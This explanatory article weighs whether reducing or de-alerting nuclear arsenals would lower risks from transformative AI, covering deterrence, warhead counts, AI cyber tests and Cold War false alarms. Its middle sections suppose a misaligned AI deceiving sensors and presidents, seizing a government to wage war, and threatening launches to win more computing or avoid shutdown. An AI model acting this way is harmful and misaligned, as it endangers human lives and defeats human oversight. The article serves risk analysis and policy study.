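# Would cutting nuclear arsenals lower the risk from transformative AI?

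## What is the proposal, and which weapons does it concern?

Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and crews could fire roughly 2,000 of them within minutes of an order. Some researchers and campaigners argue that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) are a reason to cut the arsenals, or at least to make the weapons slower to use. Much of their worry is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and some is about the more ordinary AI that armed forces are already adopting. The idea involves both nuclear arms control, which grew out of the Cold War, and AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The two fields have mostly developed separately.

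One early and very short statement of the idea comes from a competition entry. In February 2022 Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, asked the public to suggest projects for a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, and offered $5,000 for any idea good enough for the fund's website. The Future Fund (2022) gave people a week and asked them to write in its house format, which is presumably why the nuclear entry uses "we".

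That entry, *Nuclear arms reduction to lower AI risk*, is three sentences long. Its author writes that large numbers of launch-ready nuclear weapons are an existential risk in themselves (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) and are also relevant to the risks from transformative AI. A powerful AI that "decided to behave adversarially towards humans" could manipulate or use the existing launch systems to further its goals. The author calls these dynamics and the possible policy responses under-researched. The entry gives no target number and does not name which states should make the cuts.

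The title proposes arms reduction, but the text is about launch-ready weapons. A government could cut its arsenal deeply while keeping the remaining weapons ready to launch, or take weapons off launch-ready status without cutting any. The two verbs also cover more than one danger. An AI might somehow bring about a launch itself, or it might only exploit the weapons' existence, for instance by misleading the people who control them. AI safety researchers would call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

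One reader strongly agreed, because only a handful of weapons threaten all eight billion people on Earth. This reader thought that people who imagine an AI catastrophe should secure the known weapons before they worry about unimaginable new ones. The Future Fund received close to 1,000 submissions and did not include this one among its winners or honourable mentions. The entry was a proposal of the form "we should do research on X", a kind that the fund's staff later said had helped them much less than concrete lines of attack.

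Its complaint about missing research is now slightly out of date. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, reports that a funding consortium committed about $10 million in April 2025 and later supported work on how new technologies affect deterrence, the risk of crises and the prospects for arms control. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published a report on AI and nuclear risk. The general area now has money and attention, but the question of whether smaller arsenals would make AI less dangerous is only one part of that area.

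Other writers have proposed different measures. The essay "When Bits Split Atoms" proposes that governments cut warheads below the number that would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by soot from burning cities. Then, even if every attempt at prevention failed and all the remaining weapons went off, the result would be horrific but harvests would not collapse across the world. Parke (2023), of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, points to past near-misses in which a person trusted their own judgment over a machine's report. She thinks adding AI to nuclear systems makes it more likely that next time nobody will stop the launch. Her organisation wants to abolish all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends a more gradual approach, in which states move away from postures that call for prompt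 retaliation, report on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and negotiate verifiable caps and reductions.

### Deterrence and the systems behind it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which could destroy the attacker's cities. The threat works only if enough of those weapons would survive the attacker's best attempt to destroy them. An attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons, made before the opponent can use them, is called a counterforce strike. The ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. When both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither gains by striking first in a confrontation, a condition called crisis stability.

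Countries usually get a second-strike capability by hiding some of their weapons at sea. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted missile submarines early. All four argued that these submarines promote stability because they are hard to attack by surprise. But the chapter adds that a modern missile fired from a submarine close to another country's coast can arrive much faster than one fired from a silo on another continent. Neighbouring countries can therefore see a submarine as a first-strike weapon even if its owner sees it as insurance.

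Missile silos cannot be hidden, so a state that wants to be sure of using the missiles in them can plan to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead has landed. For an attack from another continent, that leaves about half an hour. China seems to be building the means to do this. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and pass an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars could then corroborate the alert. Russia and the United States likewise require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they authorise a retaliatory launch. China's government still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

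The drawback of launch on warning is that leaders have only minutes to decide, from warning data alone, whether to launch missiles they cannot call back. If they waited for a detonation, they would at least know that an attack had happened.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or prevents a launch. It has two goals: ensuring that the weapons fire when a legitimate leader orders it, even during an attack, and preventing any other launch. Measures that help with one goal can easily hurt the other. For example, an extra check guards against a mistaken launch but also delays a legitimate one. Many of these systems already use AI. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and that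 states keep it away from launch authority, targeting and crisis decisions. This remains an assumption because every nuclear-armed state keeps this part of its arsenal highly secret.

### Three ways to count the same arsenal

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, meaning that armed forces could use them, though some would need preparation first. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed, which SIPRI defines as being on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high operational alert. These are the launch-ready weapons that the competition entry refers to.

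| State | Deployed | In central storage | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
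| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

All of these figures are outside estimates, and some are less certain than others. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 above SIPRI's figure. Kristensen and Korda say the Chinese and Indian deployments in the table are educated guesses. The Federation of American Scientists gives 3,912 deployed warheads for 2026, the same as SIPRI's figure for the year before. Kristensen and Korda work for both organisations, so the figures probably differ because of when they were updated more than because of any disagreement. The numbers will get harder to check because the New START treaty between Russia and the United States, which required both countries to exchange data, expired in February 2026.

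Almost all nuclear weapons on alert are Russian or American. France and the United Kingdom keep smaller numbers on alert, and China and India may have started to do so occasionally. All the alert warheads are on ballistic missiles, so they exclude some weapons that SIPRI counts as deployed, such as the roughly 300 American warheads stored at bomber bases in the United States and the 100 to 120 American bombs at airbases in Europe. Not all warheads on missiles are on alert either. Russia and the United States together have close to 3,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, well above the world total for alert weapons, presumably in part because some submarines are in port or under repair.

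A government that promises "cuts" could therefore mean quite different things. If the nuclear-armed states dismantled every retired warhead and every warhead in central storage, the world total would fall by two-thirds, from 12,187 to 4,012. But all the launch-ready weapons would remain, so an AI or a frightened president would have as many missiles available for immediate use as before.

Conversely, states could take every alert warhead off alert without reducing the total of 12,187. This measure, known as de-alerting, involves physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch. China has shown that a nuclear power can keep its weapons off alert. For decades it kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, and most of its 620 warheads are probably still in storage, although its new silos and patrols suggest that it is relaxing this practice.

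Cutting deployed warheads falls somewhere in between. The United States now puts one warhead on each of its 400 land-based missiles and keeps another 400 warheads for them in storage. Half of the missiles can carry up to three. Taking warheads off missiles reduces what a state can fire at once, but a government that keeps the spares can put them back. In a sudden launch on a false alarm, the alert weapons would roughly limit the first salvo. If a war built up over weeks, however, both sides would have time to bring weapons out of storage, and the stockpile would be the better guide to the damage. A cap on alert weapons alone could not guarantee the nuclear-winter ceiling of "When Bits Split Atoms", which would have to cover this slower case too.

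The total number of nuclear warheads can fall while the number available for use rises. The Standard's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* puts the peak total at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and it has since fallen by over four-fifths. By SIPRI's count, the total fell by 54 during 2025 because Russia and the United States kept dismantling old weapons. Over the same year, the usable stockpile grew by about 130 and the deployed force by about 100, though part of the growth comes from SIPRI's revised view of Russian forces and part from real additions. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), 2025 was the ninth year in a row in which the number of warheads available for use rose.

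The global number of warheads probably won't keep falling for long. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that new deployments will soon outpace dismantlement, which is slowing. Russian and American deployments are both likely to rise, France's president has ordered an increase, and China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. Russia and the United States still own about 83 percent of the usable warheads, and even if China passed 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either of them. For now, any large cut has to come mostly from Russia and the United States.

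### The argument as a sum

Whether such cuts would help with AI comes down to a sum. For each route by which AI could lead to nuclear use, take the probability *p* that it happens within some period, say ten years, and multiply it by the harm *H* that would follow. Then add two terms for dangers that exist apart from those routes:

Expected harm = *p*₁*H*₁ + *p*₂*H*₂ + … + *W* + *D*

Here *W* is the expected harm from wars in which AI plays no part. *D* is the expected harm from domination, in which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the actor could impose its will on every rival. Cuts can change every term, improving some and perhaps worsening others. The proposal is right if cuts lower the total.

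Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear war this decade, that the chance of a nuclear war from ordinary causes is 1 in 100, and that either war would kill two billion people. The expected toll is 2 million deaths from the AI routes and 20 million from ordinary war. Now suppose that cuts would halve the deaths in any war but leave the probabilities unchanged. The expected toll falls from 22 million to 11 million, but 10 million of the 11 million deaths avoided are from ordinary war. With numbers like these, AI slightly strengthens the old case for disarmament but is hardly a separate case for it. It would be one only if the AI routes were about as likely as the ordinary ones, or if cuts would reduce the AI probabilities in particular. And if smaller arsenals made ordinary war more tempting, raising its chance from 1 in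 100 to slightly above 2 in 100, that would cancel the whole gain.

The real value of each term is an open empirical question, and people who favour or oppose the proposal often disagree about different terms.

AI could increase nuclear risk in several ways. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) distinguishes AI that launches weapons from AI that makes people more likely to launch them, and argues that researchers fixate on the first and neglect more realistic threats. In a study of commercial technology and nuclear security, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new pathways to nuclear use, and a greater risk of proliferation and nuclear terrorism. If AI helped a new state or group build a bomb, cutting the Russian and American arsenals would do little to limit the harm from that bomb. No nuclear weapon has yet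 gone off because of AI, so there is no track record for estimating the probability of any of these risks.

The harm term, *H*, depends partly on whether one counts only extinction or all deaths. In Scientific American, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes a project that began from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. Someone who accepts that hypothesis and counts only extinction might put *H* near zero for an arsenal of any size, in which case cuts would achieve almost nothing. Counting deaths would make *H* far larger for a war with 4,000 warheads than for one with 200.

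For *W*, it matters a good deal who cuts. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* considers what would happen if the United States destroyed all its nuclear weapons overnight. A nuclear war might then be less destructive, but the overall risk of global war would probably rise. Doubling the American arsenal, according to the article, might add more instability than deterrence. The disarmament example is extreme and concerns a single country acting alone, so it is not evidence against a negotiated cut that leaves both sides with forces able to survive an attack.

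Domination is the hardest term to estimate. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, calls nuclear deterrence the ultimate check on AI-driven power, because even a state with a massive lead in AI cannot fully impose its will while a rival can still retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. Cuts deep enough to remove that ability would raise *D*. One commenter on the competition entry wanted to go further and have a friendly AI neutralise every nuclear weapon as part of a "pivotal act", an AI safety term for one drastic step that makes the world safe from later, more dangerous systems. That would bring nearly all the nuclear harm in the sum to zero, but it would also leave whoever directed the AI without a nuclear-armed rival. How bad any resulting domination would be depends on who they are and how long it lasts. There is no agreed way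 to convert that harm into deaths, so two people could accept the same probabilities and still get different totals.

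## Could an AI cause a nuclear launch that no government wants?

An AI could in principle cause an unwanted launch in three ways: by gaining control of the equipment that fires the weapons, by feeding false information to warning systems or leaders, or by persuading or impersonating people in the chain of command. A human might well give the final order, but the launch would still be unwanted if the government would not have ordered it had it known the facts.

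An AI that causes a launch might be misaligned, or a hostile state or terrorist group might be directing it. A 2025 study by Shaw and colleagues for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, examines human adversaries with new technology and leaves aside how an AI might come to control the weapons itself. Its findings are still relevant to a misaligned AI, which would face the same obstacles as a human attacker.

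### Taking control of the launch systems

Under what American planners call the "always/never rule", nuclear weapons must always fire on the president's order and never without it (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). An AI that tried to fire a missile would have to defeat the "never" half of the rule. Disrupting communications would only damage the "always" half, which is dangerous in other ways but would not launch a missile.

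The American system's age is part of its protection. Many components use analog technology, which an intruder can't easily reach through a computer network, and the armed forces are only now replacing them with digital equipment. Hays thinks the replacements could be faster and more resilient but will also bring new vulnerabilities to cyberattack.

Other protections are deliberate. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, looks at how nuclear-armed states keep one failure from becoming a catastrophe. Cryptographic codes let the forces check that an order is genuine. Separation between units limits how much of the force any one compromised person or computer can reach. States can also require more than one party to agree before the force acts. Torges points out that commanders like the codes and the separation, which protect their control, but often resist anything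 that checks their own orders. In the United States, for example, several people have to act to carry out a launch order, but War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that the president alone decides on a launch and carries a card to prove his or her identity. The article adds that some other nuclear powers involve more than one person in the decision.

AI may eventually weaken some codes. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency sees discoveries by AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. The warning covers online banking and sensitive government data and does not mention nuclear codes. A secret code that officials print and hand over in person doesn't rely on the mathematics that protects a bank's website. It is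 not public how much of the rest of nuclear communications relies on that mathematics.

Whether the number of weapons affects this route depends on how separately they are controlled. Suppose a state has *n* weapons under fully separate control, each with a small probability *q* of an unauthorised launch in a decade. The probability of at least one such launch is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or about *nq* when *q* is tiny. If *q* were one in a million (an invented figure), the probability would be about 1 in 2,500 for 400 weapons and about 1 in 5,000 for 200, so halving the arsenal would halve the risk. But if an intruder could reach every weapon through one central point, the cut would only limit how many could be launched, and the probability of a launch would stay the same.

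The risk of an unwanted launch depends partly on how ready the weapons are. No computer command can launch a warhead stored miles from its missile. People would have to move and mount it, and other people would notice.

An AI could launch nuclear weapons without breaking in if a government gave it launch authority. An article in AI Frontiers argues that no government will, because opponents could manipulate the system's input data, there are no past nuclear wars to train it on, and political leaders are too sure of their own judgment to give away the most important decision of their lives. According to a study the article cites, the Chinese armed forces published more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, and none concerned nuclear decisions.

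That is decent evidence about current plans, but "none will" seems too strong. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. That might tempt a government, because a rival may doubt that a president would retaliate and risk losing everything, whereas a machine set to retaliate would do so regardless. An older paper, NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, lists automated retaliation among the possible uses of AI in nuclear command, but calls it highly risky and advises states to avoid it.

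### How good is AI at breaking into networks?

AI models' general cyber ability has improved very quickly. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

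The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The testers gave them only that objective. The models tested hypotheses, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

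Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled their safeguards against cyber misuse. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one built-in Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal services directly, although the designers had meant them to compromise other machines first.

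Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's design. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, one of its senior officials cautions that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But the official thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some real British company networks unaided, and expects freely downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Developers can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter.

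Another test used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated "Elite".

A nuclear command system is a very different target from Zero Energy. The models started on a machine already connected to the company's network, whereas getting any connection to isolated military equipment is much of the problem. The company used common commercial software, which a model can learn a great deal about from public documents, but nobody publishes the manuals for launch equipment. In the test, administrative control of some computers counted as success. An intruder who controlled a computer in a nuclear command system would still need a valid order and people willing to carry it out. The intruder would also probably not get 15 undisturbed hours.

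The result is therefore weak evidence that an AI could fire a missile. It is much better evidence about the ordinary networks around nuclear forces, such as those of suppliers and support organisations, where the NTI study suggests the forces are more exposed. One of the study's interviewees said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Another thought that China and Russia had already shown they could create new weaknesses in a rival's networks as well as exploit existing ones. A third described a campaign that would disable weapons rather than launch them. It would be planned over years and, once activated, would cut a state's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more.

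The study is limited as evidence because Shaw and colleagues interviewed only 32 experts, ran no technical tests and did not look for a consensus. Congress ordered the US Defense Department to conduct a technical review of the safety and security of its nuclear systems. The department has completed the review, but it is classified, so for now outsiders have to rely mostly on informed opinion.

An AI intrusion into a nuclear command network could be dangerous even if it could not launch anything. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. If an AI system interfered with such a network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Sisson notes that an autonomous system could malfunction,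 exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the affected country might be unable to tell whether the interference was accidental or ordered. A nuclear war could therefore start even if nobody had intended one or tried to deceive either government.

### Feeding false information to sensors and leaders

Russia and the United States wait for two kinds of sensor to agree, so an AI faking an attack would have to deceive both with matching data. The fake attack would also have to seem plausible to the people on duty. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false alarm partly because it showed only five missiles and he thought a real American attack would be bigger (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

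AI could make this kind of deception harder or easier. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and better software might improve how they process and verify information. Messmer thinks AI could give leaders more time by recognising patterns faster. But there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from, and if a model falsely reported an attack, its operators might have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct models vote on each warning, so that one model's error would not be enough to raise an alarm. Relying on a single AI program to process both satellite and radar data would create a similar weakness, because an adversary could fool that program instead of having to fool the satellites and radars separately.

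Leaders are probably easier to deceive than sensors. The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried about fake audio or video of people whom a president trusts, false stories that spread through many channels at once, and attacks that blind selected sensors. An adversary could use these to provoke a mistaken retaliation, or to try to make the president doubt a report of a real attack or doubt that the armed forces would obey. Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". AI Frontiers dismisses the idea of AI launching weapons itself but takes this danger seriously, noting that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Ordering a nuclear strike is still very different from sharing a fake picture online, because a leader would normally hear from generals and intelligence agencies first.

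The risk of AI causing an unwanted launch depends far more on how ready weapons are to launch than on how many there are. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate unless they are deciding whether to launch on warning. A government that waits to see whether reported missiles land would discover a false alarm before launching its own.

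Halving the arsenal would not make the false report less convincing. It might even make leaders act on it sooner, if they feared losing the few weapons they had left. Slower deceptions are harder to guard against. An AI that spent months convincing a government that its rival was preparing to attack could succeed even if every weapon took a week to launch.

### Persuading or impersonating people

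An AI could not launch a missile just by imitating a president's voice perfectly, because it would also need the codes. If it approached the crews directly, it would have to get several people to make the same mistake at the same time, and those people are there partly to check one another.

Nuclear-armed states also screen their staff to keep out people who seem unreliable or open to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues doubt that this is still enough, because screening assumes that a person's weaknesses do not depend on what an adversary does. They illustrate the change with one author's father, a meteorologist whom the US Air Force sent to a station in Montana in 1969. He usually had less than $10 in his wallet and placed one catalogue order a year, so foreign spies would have struggled to learn anything about him. The people who do such jobs now have smartphones, and foreign governments can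 buy or steal data about them. One study found that computer models that had observed about 500 of a person's actions on social media could judge that person better than a spouse could. With AI, an adversary could tailor messages to large numbers of nuclear personnel at once and keep this up for years.

The likely effect is distracted, frightened or unreliable crews. Using this to cause an unauthorised launch would be much harder, and the study does not describe anyone doing it.

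If a leader has sole authority to launch, an AI would need to persuade only one person. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would blindly follow an AI's advice against his or her own judgment. That is probably true, but a persuasive AI would try to change that judgment. One of the experts in the NTI study imagined a president reading an AI-written briefing detailed and polished enough to seem to reflect hours of careful thought by the staff. The president might trust it more than it deserved, especially if he or she had never faced or rehearsed such a decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) calls humans the most essential element of nuclear command and control. They are the best protection against the other two routes, but this route works by influencing them.

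Cutting arsenals would help modestly by leaving fewer crews for an AI to try to deceive. Taking weapons off alert would probably help more, because a launch would then take hours or days and require guards, drivers and technicians as well as the people who give and receive the order. The AI would have to keep all of them deceived for that whole time, and any of them could check the order by telephone. Advisers would also have time to talk a misled president out of launching.

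### Why would a misaligned AI want a nuclear war?

A terrorist group, or a state that wanted two of its rivals to destroy each other, might have an obvious reason to provoke a nuclear war, but a misaligned AI's motive is less clear.

The argument that an AI would want a nuclear launch is that governments are the main obstacle to it. They can cut off its electricity, seize its computers or bomb its data centres. A nuclear war would cripple those governments, and the weapons already exist, so the AI would not have to build anything. The competition entry describes roughly this scenario, in which an AI uses launch systems to further its goals.

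*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, describes a more detailed version. In this scenario, vastly superhuman intelligence and microscopic robots are impossible. An AI secretly takes over one country and rules it through people it controls. It builds a large robot workforce there, then attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, drones and nuclear weapons. It uses the nuclear weapons against hardened bunkers and anything other countries could use to retaliate.

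According to the essay, it is unlikely that anyone would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who run nuclear forces are cautious and afraid of hackers. In its scenario, the AI gets the weapons by gaining control of the government. Codes and isolated equipment would then be of little use, since the lawful leader would give the orders with the right codes. Taking weapons off alert would not help much either, because the AI would have plenty of time to bring warheads out of storage. The size of the whole stockpile would matter, though an AI that controlled a country's industry could also build more warheads.

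The same essay also gives the main counterargument, which is that an AI that started a nuclear war too early would destroy the constant electricity supply and the few data centres it depends on. In the essay's scenario, the robots therefore come before the attack. The essay estimates that building them might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. Until then, the AI would need the people who run the power stations and make the chips. A war between nuclear powers could easily hit the countries with the largest data centres.

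By the time an AI no longer needed people, it would also have weapons besides nuclear ones, and it might not need any weapons. An AI persuasive enough to talk a president into a nuclear launch could probably talk the president into something more useful to it, such as giving it more computers.

One reply is that an AI might need much less than a world economy. Solar panels last for decades and chips might too, so a system that could run on a single chip could perhaps keep going on scavenged parts, with simple robots to do the repairs. It could then start a war much earlier without destroying itself. But it would have to be far more efficient than the current leading models, which run in large data centres, and it would be giving up a working industrial world for a ruined one. A deliberate nuclear war by a misaligned AI therefore looks unlikely until machines can run most of an economy by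 themselves.

An AI could avoid destroying itself by threatening a launch instead of carrying one out, because a threat leaves the power stations standing. It might demand more computing power or a promise not to shut it down, and threaten to launch if governments refused. The competition entry's wording allows for extortion but does not explicitly describe it. For governments to believe the threat, the AI would need control over at least one weapon or a very convincing bluff. The threat would also reveal the AI, and governments would rush to disconnect the weapons and find the system. Threatening one large city might be enough, so cutting an arsenal from thousands of warheads to hundreds would barely weaken the AI's position. If crews had to spend a day preparing each weapon by hand, the AI would have very little to threaten with.

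None of this reduces the danger from an AI that accidentally enters a military network while pursuing a smaller goal, or from one that follows a human attacker's instructions.

### What would change these estimates

An AI taking control of launch systems looks like the least likely of the three routes today, but outsiders know little about these systems, so new information could change that considerably. The UK AI Security Institute plans to improve the isolation in its next version of Zero Energy and to test models from outside the network as well as inside. The estimated probability should rise if models succeeded from outside, against alert human defenders and on unfamiliar equipment. It should also rise if a nuclear-armed state adopted automated retaliation, or if its new digital equipment turned out to have links to ordinary networks. It should fall sharply if a declassified finding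 showed that no networked computer can produce a valid launch order. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out new safety reviews that take account of AI. Outsiders would learn more from even a short public summary of one such review than from another round of interviews.

The most worrying evidence about deception would be that a government had moved its nuclear forces or put them on alert because of fabricated material. Exercises could provide evidence before a crisis. Organisers could feed realistic fakes to warning crews and to officials playing the president, then record how many people caught them and how long it took. Similar exercises could test whether an AI can talk trained officers into breaking procedure, and whether a second officer stops the breach. Good results would be most reassuring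 if the exercises used current models, since those from two years ago are much weaker.

We can observe how much a misaligned AI would lose from a nuclear war more easily than we can test its motive, because a system that planned to harm people would have reason to hide that plan. The fewer people it takes to keep power stations, chip factories and data centres running, the less the AI would lose.

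## Does military use of AI make leaders more likely to launch?

Leaders could also order a nuclear launch deliberately, with every system under their control, because AI had changed what they knew, what they feared or how long they had to think. According to *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, the danger of a military use of AI depends on what role people keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Cold War false alarms are the best evidence on how much the human role matters.

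### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, test software somehow fed a simulation of a massive Soviet missile attack into the live warning display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning centre. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Bomber crews boarded their planes.

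The people on duty had some reason to doubt the alarm because there was no crisis at the time. They also contacted the radar sites, where operators saw no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Satellite data showed nothing either, and after six minutes leaders decided against retaliation.

The 1983 alarm came at a worse moment. On 26 September, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles (National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*). Lieutenant Colonel Petrov, the duty officer, thought five missiles were too few for a real attack and did not fully trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, and the "missiles" turned out to be sunlight glinting off clouds (Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who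 Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*). Petrov could not be sure he was right when he made the report. According to a press account in the National Security Archive, he relaxed only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles should already have landed.

Petrov doubted the 1983 warning because it showed too few missiles for a real attack. That reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the false warning showed a simulated attack as big as a real one. Independent sensors showed that no attack was under way. In both cases the people on duty helped by asking whether the warning made sense and by looking for other evidence. Requiring a human to approve every launch would do little to protect against a mistaken launch if that person saw only one AI-written summary and could not check it.

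The technical fixes worked less well. In May and June 1980, NORAD's computers produced three more false warnings in two weeks. In *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers had changed the program after the second warning to detect a repeat, but that it did not immediately detect the third. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though engineers could not make it fail again in tests. Brown told Carter to expect other malfunctions and to rely on "human safeguards".

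An aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m., probably during one of the 1980 alarms, to report an all-out Soviet attack. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, the aide called again to say the report was false. The National Security Archive places the incident in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m.

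Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that these episodes prove the safeguards work. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of the alarms, or if relations had been worse, American officers might have launched bombers or done something more dangerous. A handful of alarms that ended well is not enough to tell how often one would end badly.

### Would better machines prevent the next one?

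AI could plausibly make such errors rarer. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, says that AI will greatly help early warning and that keeping it out of nuclear command altogether would be "profoundly wrong". He thinks only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, adds that faster detection could give a president more time to choose between retaliating at once and waiting out the attack. PBS argues that the main strategic role of warning systems in past false alarms was to reassure leaders that nobody was attacking them. Better sensors should allow warning systems to give that reassurance sooner.

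Some kinds of AI would make errors harder to investigate. Messmer distinguishes rules-based programs, which apply the same logic every time, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data in ways that people struggle to follow. Engineers traced the 1980 messages to wrong digits and a suspect chip. They might find no such fault in a neural network that mistook clouds for missiles.

Better machines could also lead people to check less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has ten serious false alarms in a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about 1 in 100. If AI halved the number of alarms but made leaders three times as likely to act on each one, the chance would rise to 1.5 in 100. People do tend to rely too heavily on machines, which psychologists call automation bias. Earlier research found that people make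 more errors of this kind with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Petrov was sceptical partly because his satellites were unreliable, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years might not question an alarm.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for automation bias and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice that might be wrong, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

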